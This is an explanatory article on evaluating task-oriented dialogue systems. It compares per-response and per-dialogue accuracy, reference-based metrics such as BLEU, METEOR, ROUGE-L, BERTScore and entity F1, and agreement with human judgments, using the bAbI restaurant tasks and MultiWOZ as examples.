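# Why per-response accuracy may not track human judgments of task-oriented dialogue systems

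## Task-oriented dialogue systems and what it means to score a reply

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as booking a table or finding a train. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems*, describe the ideal task-oriented dialogue as one that meets the user's goal in as few exchanges as possible. Programs built for companionship or small talk have no such task, and their makers may welcome a long conversation.

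Developers of a task-oriented dialogue system need to know whether a new version is better than the old one. A common test uses the transcript of an earlier conversation. At each point where the assistant spoke, the system produces its own reply, and a program checks whether that reply matches the recorded one, called the reference response. The share of replies that match is the per-response accuracy, also called turn accuracy. People who read the same replies, or who use the system, may reach a different conclusion about which version is better.

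### A restaurant booking

Suppose a user types that she wants to book an Italian restaurant in the city centre. The system needs four pieces of information, called slots, before it can search: cuisine, area, price range and party size. Her first message fills two of them. The system asks about the price range, and she says cheap. It asks how many people are coming, and she says four. The system then sends an API call, a request in a fixed format from one program to another, to a database of restaurants. Two restaurants match, Da Marco and Bella Roma. The system offers Da Marco, and she accepts and asks for seven o'clock on Friday. The system books the table and gives her a reference number.

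The transcript of this invented conversation holds five outputs from the system:

| Output | Recorded text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What price range would you like? | requests the price range |
| 2 | How many people will be dining? | requests the party size |
| 3 | API call: Italian, centre, cheap, 4 people | queries the database |
| 4 | Da Marco is a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. Shall I book it? | informs, and offers a booking |
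| 5 | Your table for four at Da Marco is booked for 7 pm on Friday. Your reference number is K7Q2. | confirms the booking |

The pattern comes from *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016). Its restaurant tests use the same four slots and include API calls among the outputs a system must get right.

A turn is whatever one speaker says before the other takes over, and the dialogue history is everything both have said before the reply in question. The right-hand column gives the dialogue act of each spoken reply, which is what the reply does, regardless of its wording. For example, "How many of you will there be?" would perform the same act as output 2. One reply can perform several acts at once, as output 4 does. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) presents a collection of about 10,000 written conversations that many researchers use as a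 test, and reports that almost 60% of the turns in it have more than one act.

### Where the reference responses come from

A reference response records what a person or program replied on one occasion. Some come from people doing their jobs. Bordes and colleagues collected around 4,000 chats from an online concierge service, where human operators booked restaurants for customers and looked places up on Yelp or OpenTable. The chats include typing errors and customers who go off topic.

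Researchers without such a service can pay crowd workers to play both user and assistant, a method called Wizard of Oz. In the original version, as *Taskmaster-1* (2019) explains, users believe they are talking to an automated assistant while a hidden person controls the replies. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, moved the method to a crowdsourcing site. One worker received a task, such as finding a Chinese restaurant in the north of the city. Another, the wizard, entered the user's wishes in a form, saw a table of matching restaurants and typed a reply. Each worker read the conversation so far and added a single turn, so several people could play the same assistant. The team collected roughly 680 dialogues in about three days for about $400. Budzianowski and colleagues scaled the procedure up to 1,249 workers and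 10,438 dialogues, covering restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and other domains.

The workers had more freedom in some collections than in others. *Where is the context?* (2020) points out that the MultiWOZ wizard chose what to reply, whereas in another large collection a schema fixed the dialogue acts and workers only rephrased them. A single worker wrote both sides of 7,708 conversations in *Taskmaster-1*.

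The assistant in a recorded conversation may also have been a machine. For one test, Bordes and colleagues converted conversations between people and earlier automated restaurant systems. Those systems made speech-recognition errors, misinterpreted requests and varied the order of their questions, so a new system that matches the record perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. For five other tests, they generated the conversations with a simulator that, unlike a human wizard typing replies, limited the assistant to 20 sentence patterns and a fixed order of questions. By design, the reference response is the only right answer in the simulated conversations, and a program of hand-written rules can score 100%.

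Matching is attractive because it is cheap and repeatable and needs no users. In the tests by Bordes and colleagues, the system picks its reply from a candidate set, a fixed list of 4,212 utterances and API calls in the simulated tasks, and a computer can check the choice in almost no time. Deriu and colleagues note that a study with users takes careful preparation and money to pay participants. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, add that developers cannot afford human judges every time they adjust a setting, and that one judge's scores can shift with mood. Fixed data also let two laboratories compare systems on identical inputs, which is partly why Bordes and colleagues preferred them to live tests with crowd workers.

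The workshop report still rates human evaluation as far more accurate, because people consider the whole conversation before judging a reply. It also says that most researchers keep using familiar metrics, whatever their accuracy, because switching would mean rerunning earlier systems or giving up comparisons with them.

### What people judge

"Human judgment" can refer to different measurements. A judge may read a dialogue history and one reply and rate that reply, say for appropriateness, without using the system. Or a person may hold a live conversation with the system and rate it afterwards. Task success is a separate measure of whether the task was done, which in the example means that the user now has a table for four on Friday at a cheap Italian restaurant. Neither rating settles this, but researchers can often determine it from the log and the database without asking for an opinion.

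These measurements can disagree. Output 5 looks faultless on the page even if no booking ever reached Da Marco. A user who had to repeat her party size three times may give a poor rating even though she got her table. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate these systems, gives an invented example of a customer returning shoes. The chatbot fails to understand her and passes her to an employee, who solves the problem. She may be satisfied with the conversation as a whole even though the chatbot did little to help, so the review recommends asking separately about the conversation and the chatbot.

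The review covers 122 studies and finds 109 constructs in them. A construct is an abstract quality, such as satisfaction, that a researcher has to define before measuring it. The four most frequent were satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency, and researchers measured them in very different ways:

- Satisfaction came only from people, nearly always through surveys. One study asked for a single rating from 0 to 5, another used four questions, and others borrowed a standard ten-item usability questionnaire.
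- Correctness often meant an automatic score for one component, such as the part that recognises what the user wants. Studies that surveyed people about correctness relied on a single question.
- Quality had the loosest meaning. Researchers measured it by response time, by reply length, by survey, and by BLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation that compares a reply with a reference text.
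- Efficiency meant the number of turns, the elapsed time, or the user's impression of either. The impression may matter more: the reviewers cite research in which perceived waiting time predicted satisfaction better than actual waiting time.

Surveys and ratings appeared in 81 of the 122 papers. Few papers defined the construct they were measuring, and collectively they used BLEU as a proxy for more than five different constructs. When a paper reports that a metric "agrees with human judgment", the first thing to check is therefore which question the judges answered.

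### Correlation and agreement

To test a metric, researchers collect its scores and people's ratings for the same outputs and compute a correlation. Write $x_k$ for the metric's score on output $k$, $z_k$ for the human rating, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ for the averages. Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})(z_k-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (z_k-\bar{z})^2}}$$

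Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw scores, so it reaches 1 whenever the two orderings agree, even if the relation is curved. Both ignore differences of scale, so a metric scored from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 5. Mehri and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not by itself show that a metric is bad, since the metric and the judges may be measuring different qualities, and the ratings may be unreliable.

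Where two judges sort items into categories, such as appropriate and inappropriate, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge had assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. The correction can be large. When Braggaar and colleagues had two people decide which of 64 papers belonged in their review, they agreed on 51, or 80%. Their kappa was only 0.491, which implies that chance would have produced about 60% agreement.

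Budzianowski and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic that allows more than two judges, to check how consistently crowd workers labelled dialogue acts. A first trial gave a kappa of 0.704, but many of the labels were still very poor. After the team screened and trained the workers, the average rose to 0.884 over 291 turns. This consistency also matters when testing metrics, because no metric's scores can closely match every judge's if the judges disagree.

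The correlation between a metric and human ratings also depends on whether it is measured across systems or across single replies. System-level agreement is the extent to which mean metric scores and mean human ratings put the systems in the same order. Response-level agreement is the extent to which scores and ratings agree on individual replies. The invented figures below show how far the two can diverge. Two systems each reply at the same five points in a dialogue. A reply scores 1 if it matches the reference response and 0 otherwise, and judges rate every reply from 1 to 5.

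| Invented data | System A: match | System A: rating | System B: match | System B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Reply 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Reply 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Reply 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

System A scores higher than the other system on both the metric and the judges' ratings. But the five matching replies have an average rating of 2.8, compared with 4.2 for the five that do not match, and the Pearson correlation between score and rating over all ten replies is −0.68. A manager could have used the metric to choose the better system, but a developer who used it to remove bad replies would have removed the ones the judges rated higher on average. Even the correct ranking is weak evidence for the metric, because with two systems and no ties, the system-level correlation must be either 1 or −1,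 and a coin toss would get the order right half the time.

Response-level agreement can be calculated in several ways. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three: pooling all the replies, as in the calculation above; correlating across systems for each input and then averaging; and correlating across inputs for each system and then averaging. The paper combines these three groupings, plus the system-level one, with three coefficients and applies the twelve resulting measures to 32 metrics. On a set of news summaries, no two measures ranked the metrics identically. Pooling with Pearson's coefficient separated the metrics best and gave the most stable rankings. Only one of the six data sets consisted of dialogue, but in dialogue too, two studies of the same metric can disagree because they grouped the scores differently.

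A higher matching score may correspond to better human judgments of a system but not of an individual reply. This may also depend on whether the judgments come from ratings of written replies, live conversations, or task completion.

### Reference matching in 2025 and 2026

The review by Braggaar and colleagues (2026) cannot show how common matching is now, because its systematic search ended in December 2021 and it excluded papers that evaluated only with BLEU or F-scores. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU was the most frequent automatic metric for dialogue, though this finding covers dialogue of every kind. Among the 2025 papers, across all the text-generation tasks studied, 46% used an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate outputs) and 43% used human evaluation.

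*DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows what it calls the standard protocol on MultiWOZ. It reports BLEU against the recorded reply, along with two measures of whether the system found the right entity and met the user's requests. A combined score adds BLEU to the average of the other two, so it still depends partly on how closely the system's wording matches the recorded reply. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) reports the same four scores. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) instead uses LLM judges to rate whole conversations and to decide whether each of the user's requests was resolved.

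## How per-response and per-dialogue accuracy are computed

Per-response accuracy counts a reply as correct only if it matches the reference response, whereas BLEU gives partial credit for resemblance. The restaurant tests by Bordes and colleagues use the simplest kind of match because the system picks a reply from a list instead of writing one.

### From a transcript to a score

To score output 4 in the previous section's booking transcript, the offer of Da Marco, a test program gives the system everything recorded up to that point: the user's messages, the assistant's earlier outputs and the database results. The system then ranks all the candidates. In the simulated tasks, the 4,212 candidates are all the assistant utterances and API calls in the training, validation and test dialogues, so the reference response is always among them. A random guess would be right about once in 4,212 attempts.

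The main learned system in these tests was a memory network, a neural network that stores each earlier utterance as a list of numbers. It weights the stored utterances by their relevance to the user's latest message, assigns a probability to every candidate reply, and outputs the most probable one.

If the system's top-ranked reply is the reference response, the system scores 1, and otherwise 0. For the concierge chats, however, the team accepted a reference response ranked anywhere in the top ten. When the program moves on to output 5, it supplies the recorded output 4, whatever the system chose there. *Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) explicitly describes the same step, in which the system receives the true history at every turn.

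Suppose there are $D$ dialogues and dialogue $d$ has $T_d$ system outputs. Write $y_{d,t}$ for the reference response at turn $t$, $\hat{y}_{d,t}$ for the system's reply, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$\text{per-response accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T_d}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{d,t}=y_{d,t}]}{\sum_{d=1}^{D}T_d}$$

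$$\text{per-dialogue accuracy} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\prod_{t=1}^{T_d}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{d,t}=y_{d,t}]$$

The product in the second formula equals 1 only if every reply in the dialogue matches. A system that gets outputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 right but offers Bella Roma at output 4 has a per-response accuracy of 80% on this transcript and a per-dialogue accuracy of 0%.

Per-response accuracy gives every output the same weight, so "you're welcome" counts as much as the database query. Williams and colleagues show a sample conversation from the simulated data with 16 system outputs. Five are specific to this user: the API call, three restaurant suggestions and a phone number. The other 11 are stock sentences such as "i'm on it". A system that got all 11 right and the other five wrong would score 69% without finding the user a restaurant.

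In the original tests, a simple model that compared word vectors scored 75.4% per response on full conversations but did not get a single conversation entirely right. It could usually greet the user, ask them to wait and issue an API call, but it could not interpret what the database returned. *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data* (2017) calls the per-response score misleading on its own because the memory networks it tested predicted most turns well but the final API calls very poorly.

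### The five simulated tasks

Bordes and colleagues built the bAbI dialogue tasks, a set of simulated conversations, on a database of invented restaurants. Each restaurant has a cuisine, a location, a price range, a rating from 1 to 8, an address and a phone number, and can seat only one size of party. The simulator picks a request at random, such as British food in London for six people at an expensive restaurant, and builds a conversation around it from sentence patterns. Tasks 1 to 4 each cover one stage of a booking, and task 5 combines them. The table shows the memory network's results from 2016.

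| Task | What the system must do | Average system outputs | Per-response accuracy | Per-dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for the missing slots, then issue an API call | 7 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 | Update the API call after the user changes her request, one to four times | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Suggest restaurants from the highest rating down until the user accepts one | 10 | 74.9% | 2.0% |
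| 4 | Give the restaurant's phone number, its address or both | 4 | 59.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | Conduct the full conversation | 18 | 96.1% | 49.4% |

Exact matching is fair here because the simulated assistant asks its questions in a fixed order and with fixed wording, so only one reply is right at each point. The score would count asking about party size before price as an error, even though a real diner would not mind. But the system has 1,000 training dialogues to learn the order from, and hand-written rules can follow it perfectly.

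Many of the errors on these tasks would also matter to a user. On task 4, the memory network often gave the address of the wrong restaurant because its numerical representations of different addresses and phone numbers were too similar to tell apart. *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (Liu and Perez, 2016) reports a variant that scored 57.2% per response and 0% per dialogue on the same task. The simulator's settings suggest that this variant answered every request for an address or phone number wrongly and got everything else right. A quarter of the simulated users ask for the phone number, a quarter for the address and half for both, an average of 1.5 requests per dialogue. *Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) counts an average of 3.5 system outputs per dialogue, so such a system would score 2 out of 3.5, or 57.1%, and fail every dialogue.

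Bordes and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by adding match features, which indicate when a candidate response contains, for example, a phone number that has already appeared in the conversation or the database results. With these features, the memory network scored 100% on task 4 in both per-response and per-dialogue accuracy.

The team also built a second test set for each task, using restaurants, cuisines and locations that never occur in the training dialogues. On the full conversations in this set, the memory network's per-response accuracy fell to 65.5%, or 77.7% with match features, and it made at least one error in every dialogue in both cases.

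### Systems that write their own replies

*A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric and Manning, 2017) uses a different test for per-response accuracy because its model generates replies instead of choosing them from a list. The model produces a reply one token (a word or other small unit of text) at a time, and the reply counts as correct only if every token matches the corresponding token in the reference response. Williams and colleagues also require the system's output to match the reference character for character.

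This test is stricter than ranking. If the reference response is "What price range would you like?", a generating system that writes "Which price range would you like?" gets no credit. A ranking system can make that mistake only if the second sentence is in its candidate set, and it can't produce a garbled sentence unless the set contains one.

*Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) gives an example of a small difference in wording. A driver asks for the address of a petrol station. The system answers that Valero "is located at" 200 Alester Ave, and the reference response says it "is at" the same address. The researchers scored those conversations with softer metrics, but under exact matching the reply would have scored zero.

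The Hybrid Code Network of Williams and colleagues falls between choosing a response and writing one. A neural network selects a template such as "\<name\> serves \<cuisine\> food", and ordinary program code fills in the blanks. The developers also wrote rules that block impossible steps, such as suggesting a restaurant before any database results have arrived. On task 5 with unfamiliar restaurants, the system scored 100% on both per-response and per-dialogue accuracy.

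More recent tests of large language models keep the recorded history but may compare actions rather than wording. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) cuts 1,004 recorded customer-service conversations into 6,953 partial ones, each ending with a customer's message. The model must pick the instruction that applies and predict the agent's next action from a list of 30, plus an option to do nothing further. The correct action is the next step in the recorded workflow. The best of six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the right instruction 83% of the time, but got both the instruction and the action right only 39% of the time.

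### How the two scores are related

If a system gets each reply right with probability $p$, and an error at one turn makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, then the probability of getting all $T$ replies right is $p$ multiplied by itself $T$ times, or $p^T$. For the memory network on task 5, with about 18 system outputs per dialogue, this gives

$$0.961^{18} \approx 0.49$$

The reported per-dialogue accuracy is 49.4%, so a system that gets 24 out of 25 responses right still has at least one mismatch in about half of its dialogues.

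The close agreement is partly luck, because with 18 outputs in every dialogue, a per-response accuracy of 96.1% is compatible with any per-dialogue accuracy from about 30% to 96%. At that score, dialogues contain an average of 0.7 errors each. If no dialogue contained more than one error, about 70% of dialogues would fail and 30% would pass. If the errors were concentrated in as few dialogues as possible, 3.9% of dialogues would have every output wrong and the rest would pass.

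The next table compares the $p^{18}$ estimate with results reported on task 5 between 2016 and 2019. Madotto and colleagues built the sequence-to-sequence baselines, which generate text word by word. Attention lets such a model focus on particular words in the history.

| System | Per-response accuracy | Per-dialogue accuracy if errors were independent | Reported per-dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
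| Memory network with match features | 93.4% | 29% | 19.7% |
| Memory network | 96.1% | 49% | 49.4% |
| Gated memory network with match features | 98.0% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Sequence-to-sequence with attention | 98.4% | 75% | 87.3% |
| Sequence-to-sequence without attention | 98.8% | 80% | 81.5% |
| Global-to-local memory pointer network | 99.2% | 87% | 89.7% |

The memory network with match features falls well short of the estimate. Differences in dialogue length cannot explain this, because they would raise the expected pass rate. If half the dialogues had 12 outputs and half had 24, a per-response accuracy of 93.4% would give pass rates of 44% and 19%. The average would be 32%, compared with 29% if every dialogue had 18 outputs. The errors must have been spread across more dialogues than they would be by chance. That can happen when a system fails on something that most conversations contain,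 such as the addresses and phone numbers in task 4.

On the task 5 test set, the model without attention has higher per-response accuracy, but the model with attention has higher per-dialogue accuracy. The test set has 1,000 dialogues and roughly 18,000 responses. The model without attention made about 216 errors, spread across 185 dialogues. The model with attention made more errors, about 288, but they fell in only 127 dialogues.

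*ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) uses the same two scores for language models answering yes-or-no questions about chaotic systems in dialogues of three to six turns. GPT-4 answered 94.0% of all the benchmark's questions correctly and got 69.4% of the dialogues entirely right. LLaMA-3 70B answered fewer questions correctly (91.6%) but got more dialogues entirely right (75.5%). Thomas uses $p^T$ as a rough guide to per-dialogue accuracy and warns that errors within a dialogue tend to cluster, because a mistake about a system may carry over into later answers.

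Per-dialogue accuracy also depends on where a transcript ends. Williams and colleagues met this problem with customer-support logs from their own company, Microsoft. They read each log up to the first wrong action by the existing rule-based system, replaced that action with the right one and discarded the rest, since nobody could know how the customer would have responded. The rule-based system was thus bound to fail every shortened dialogue, while its rival faced fewer turns on which to fail. They therefore dropped per-dialogue accuracy for the comparison and counted how often each system went longer without an error:

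$$\Delta P = \frac{C(\text{new system lasts longer}) - C(\text{old system lasts longer})}{C(\text{all dialogues})}$$

Here $C$ is a number of test dialogues. A positive $\Delta P$ favours the new system, and the Hybrid Code Network's $\Delta P$ became positive after training on about 30 dialogues.

### Task 6: conversations with real people

The sixth task tests whether systems that do well in simulation can handle real users. Its data comes from the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC2), a 2014 competition in which systems had to infer what the user wanted at each turn, using recordings of crowd workers talking to automated restaurant-information systems. Bordes and colleagues converted the data into the format of their other tasks. They used the transcribed speech as the dialogue, worked out the API calls from the competition's labels and inserted the calls with their results.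 They also gave each restaurant a rating so that a system could predict which one the assistant would suggest. Task 6 has three slots (cuisine, location and price range), 2,406 candidates, 1,117 test dialogues and about eight system outputs per dialogue.

The conversion could not make the assistant fully predictable. In one conversation, a user asks for canapés and the assistant replies that no such restaurant exists, but the transcript contains no API call. The system under test cannot look this up. Williams and colleagues worked around this by searching the training dialogues for requests that had produced no results and giving their system the list.

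Hand-written rules are perfect on tasks 1 to 5 but do badly on task 6. The team wrote 28 rules and extracted 21 sentence patterns from the training data, but the resulting program matched a third of the reference responses. The table gives results on the task 6 test set from 2016 to 2018. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some systems choose from the candidate set and others have to match every token.

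| System | Year | How it produces a reply | Per-response accuracy | Per-dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 2016 | Fills in sentence patterns | 33.3% | 0% |
| Memory network | 2016 | Picks from the candidate set | 41.1% | 0% |
| Gated memory network with match features | 2016 | Picks from the candidate set | 48.7% | 1.4% |
| Copy-augmented model | 2017 | Generates each token | 48.0% | 1.5% |
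| Hybrid Code Network, best per response | 2017 | Picks a template and fills it in | 55.6% | 1.3% |
| Hybrid Code Network, best per dialogue | 2017 | Picks a template and fills it in | 53.1% | 1.9% |
| Mem2Seq, best per response | 2018 | Generates each token | 45.0% | 0.5% |

Eric and Manning's copy-augmented model can copy restaurant names and other details from the dialogue history. It scored 59.2% on the development data and 48.0% on the test data, perhaps partly because the challenge deliberately used different dialogue policies for training and testing.

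Seo, Min and colleagues (2016), in *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering*, reported an error rate of 48.9% on task 6, so later papers listed their system's accuracy as about 51%. Madotto and colleagues examined the released code and found that it computed per-response accuracy incorrectly. They corrected the task 6 accuracy to 43.8% and lowered the task 4 accuracy from 85.7% to 57.2%, the same score as several other models that could not distinguish addresses from phone numbers.

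Per-dialogue accuracy never reaches 2% in the table. This is roughly in line with the $p^T$ estimate, which gives 0.9% for a per-response accuracy of 55.6% over eight turns. Scores this low can hardly separate one system from another, since 1.3% is about 15 dialogues out of 1,117 and the gap between 1.3% and 1.9% is about seven. By the same estimate, a system would need to match nearly 92% of the reference responses for half the dialogues to pass.

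Some researchers nevertheless treat per-dialogue accuracy as a measure of whether users achieved their goals. Bordes and colleagues introduced it as a measure of goal completion and took a score of 0 to mean that no dialogue had achieved its goal. Madotto and colleagues said the score can be considered the task-completion rate, and Wu and colleagues label it "completion rate" in their results. The labels are easy to confuse. One sentence in Wu and colleagues' paper gives 92.0% as a task-completion rate, but their results table lists that figure as per-response accuracy and gives a completion rate of 21.7%.

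The Hybrid Code Network's per-dialogue accuracy was 100% on simulated bookings and about 2% in task 6. An example from Eric and Manning suggests that these figures are not completion rates. A user asks for an Australian restaurant. The recorded assistant checks that it has understood the cuisine, while their model asks which part of town the user has in mind. The model's question moves the search forward, but the entire dialogue counts as failed because the question differs from the recorded response. Per-dialogue accuracy therefore does not measure how many failed dialogues would have left a user without a restaurant.

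## Partial credit for shared words and matching entities

If the recorded reply confirms the cuisine, exact matching gives the question "what part of town do you have in mind?" a zero, the same score as gibberish. Some metrics give partial credit for shared words, similar meaning, or the right names and numbers. Eric and Manning reported two of these, BLEU and entity F1, alongside per-response accuracy.

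### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the rationale that good translations share many n-grams with human ones. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, so "phone number" is a 2-gram. For each n-gram length, BLEU starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in a reference text.

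Precision alone is easy to inflate. Output 4 in the booking transcript, the offer of Da Marco, contains the word "restaurant" once. A reply that repeated "restaurant" four times would have a single-word precision of 100% against it. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in a reference, which lowers the precision to 1/4. A system could also score well by writing only two or three words that are likely to be in the reference, so BLEU applies a brevity penalty to output shorter than the reference.

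Write $c(g,\hat{y}_i)$ for the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the system's output $\hat{y}_i$, and $R_i$ for the set of references for that output. $L_{\text{sys}}$ and $L_{\text{ref}}$ are the total lengths of the outputs and the references. Then

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i\sum_g \min\left(c(g,\hat{y}_i),\ \max_{y\in R_i} c(g,y)\right)}{\sum_i\sum_g c(g,\hat{y}_i)}$$

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-L_{\text{ref}}/L_{\text{sys}}}\right)\left(\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_n\right)^{1/N}$$

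where $g$ runs over all n-grams of length $n$. $N$ is usually 4, and papers often multiply the result by 100. The denominator of $p_n$ counts the n-grams in the system's output. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, print a version that divides by the reference's n-grams, which would measure recall, the share of the reference that the reply covers.

Suppose the system replies "Da Marco is a cheap Italian restaurant" and leaves out the location and the offer to book. Every n-gram in this reply occurs in output 4, so all four precisions equal 1. But the reply has 7 words and the reference has 14, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and the BLEU score is the same.

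The question about the part of town scores worse. The reference response is "you are looking for an australian restaurant right?" Without punctuation, the system's question has nine words, and only "you" appears in the reference, so $p_1 = 1/9$. None of its eight word pairs appears there, so $p_2 = 0$, and no longer sequence can match. BLEU-1 is 0.11, and BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are zero. Eric and Manning considered the question perfectly reasonable, yet it scores zero on BLEU-4, just as it does under exact matching.

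### From whole test sets to single replies

Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, explain that BLEU was intended to score a whole document, in which at least one sentence will share a four-word sequence with its reference, rather than a single sentence. The formula adds up the matches from all outputs before dividing, so a sentence with no matching sequence lowers the document's score without making it zero. BLEU then multiplies the precisions for different sequence lengths, so when it scores one sentence, a zero at any length makes the score zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warn that sentence-level BLEU can therefore be meaningless.

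BLEU also works best with several references, because an n-gram earns credit if any of them contains it. The translation data that Banerjee and Lavie used had four references per sentence. A dialogue transcript normally has one reply at each point, so every other wording counts as an error. A booking agent also has more freedom than a translator, because the source text fixes what a translation must express, while a dialogue history often leaves several sensible next steps.

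Smoothing methods deal with the zeros. Chen and Cherry compare seven, of which three are easy to apply by hand to the question about the part of town:

- Replacing each zero match count with 0.1 gives a BLEU-4 of 0.02.
- The official toolkit of NIST, the US standards agency, counts half a match for the first length with no matches, a quarter for the next and an eighth for the one after. This gives 0.05.
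- Adding one to the matched and total counts for every length above single words gives 0.12.

The same reply can thus score about five times as high in one paper as in another. On translation data, smoothing improved agreement with human judges about single sentences but hardly changed the ranking of systems. Smoothing also cannot make up for a lack of shared words. "I hope you enjoy the football match this evening" also has nine words and shares only "you" with the reference, so it gets the same score as the sensible question under all three methods.

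### Looser ways to match words

METEOR, another translation metric, pairs up words in the two texts. It starts with identical words, then pairs words with the same stem, such as "booked" and "booking", and finally synonyms. From these pairs it computes precision $P$ and recall $R$, giving most of the weight to recall. To take account of word order, it groups the paired words into chunks, which are runs that are adjacent in both texts:

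$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3\right)$$

This is the 2005 version. A single matched word is enough for a score above zero, and a synonym no longer costs anything.

ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. Lin's *ROUGE* defines it by the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. If precision and recall have equal weight, the score is twice the length of that list divided by the combined length of the texts. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, even though it reverses who killed whom.

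Embedding metrics compare the meanings of words instead of their spellings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The simplest metric Liu and colleagues describe averages the embeddings in each reply and measures the angle between the two averages. A variant, vector extrema, keeps the most extreme value in each position instead of the average, which gives less weight to common words. Greedy matching pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other reply.

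Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use greedy matching with embeddings from a language model, which gives the same word different numbers in different sentences. Write $\mathbf{y}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j$ for the embeddings of tokens in the reference $y$ and the reply $\hat{y}$, each scaled to length 1. Then

$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i\max_j \mathbf{y}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j \qquad P_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_j\max_i \mathbf{y}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j$$

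and BERTScore is usually their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Users can give rare words more weight. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so the team also offers a rescaled version in which two random sentences score about zero.

BERTScore is better than BLEU at recognising paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is less reliable when two sentences use the same words to mean different things, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. On a test of sentence pairs with shared words, BERTScore ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 68.5% of the time, compared with 52.7% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

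Partial credit for shared words and matching entities does not raise the score of the question about the part of town much, because the question performs a different dialogue act from the reference response and so is not a paraphrase of it.

### Entity F1

In a booking, a restaurant's name or phone number matters more than the words around it. Entity F1 ignores everything except such database values. If $E_i$ is the set of entities in reference response $i$ and $\hat{E}_i$ is the set in the system's reply, then

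$$P=\frac{\sum_i|\hat{E}_i\cap E_i|}{\sum_i|\hat{E}_i|}\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i|\hat{E}_i\cap E_i|}{\sum_i|E_i|}\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The sums pool the entities from all replies, a procedure called micro-averaging. Stock sentences such as "you're welcome" affect per-response accuracy but not this score, because they contain no entities. The wording around the entities doesn't matter either. In *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) also convert each entity to a standard form before scoring, so "20 Main Street" matches other ways of writing the same address.

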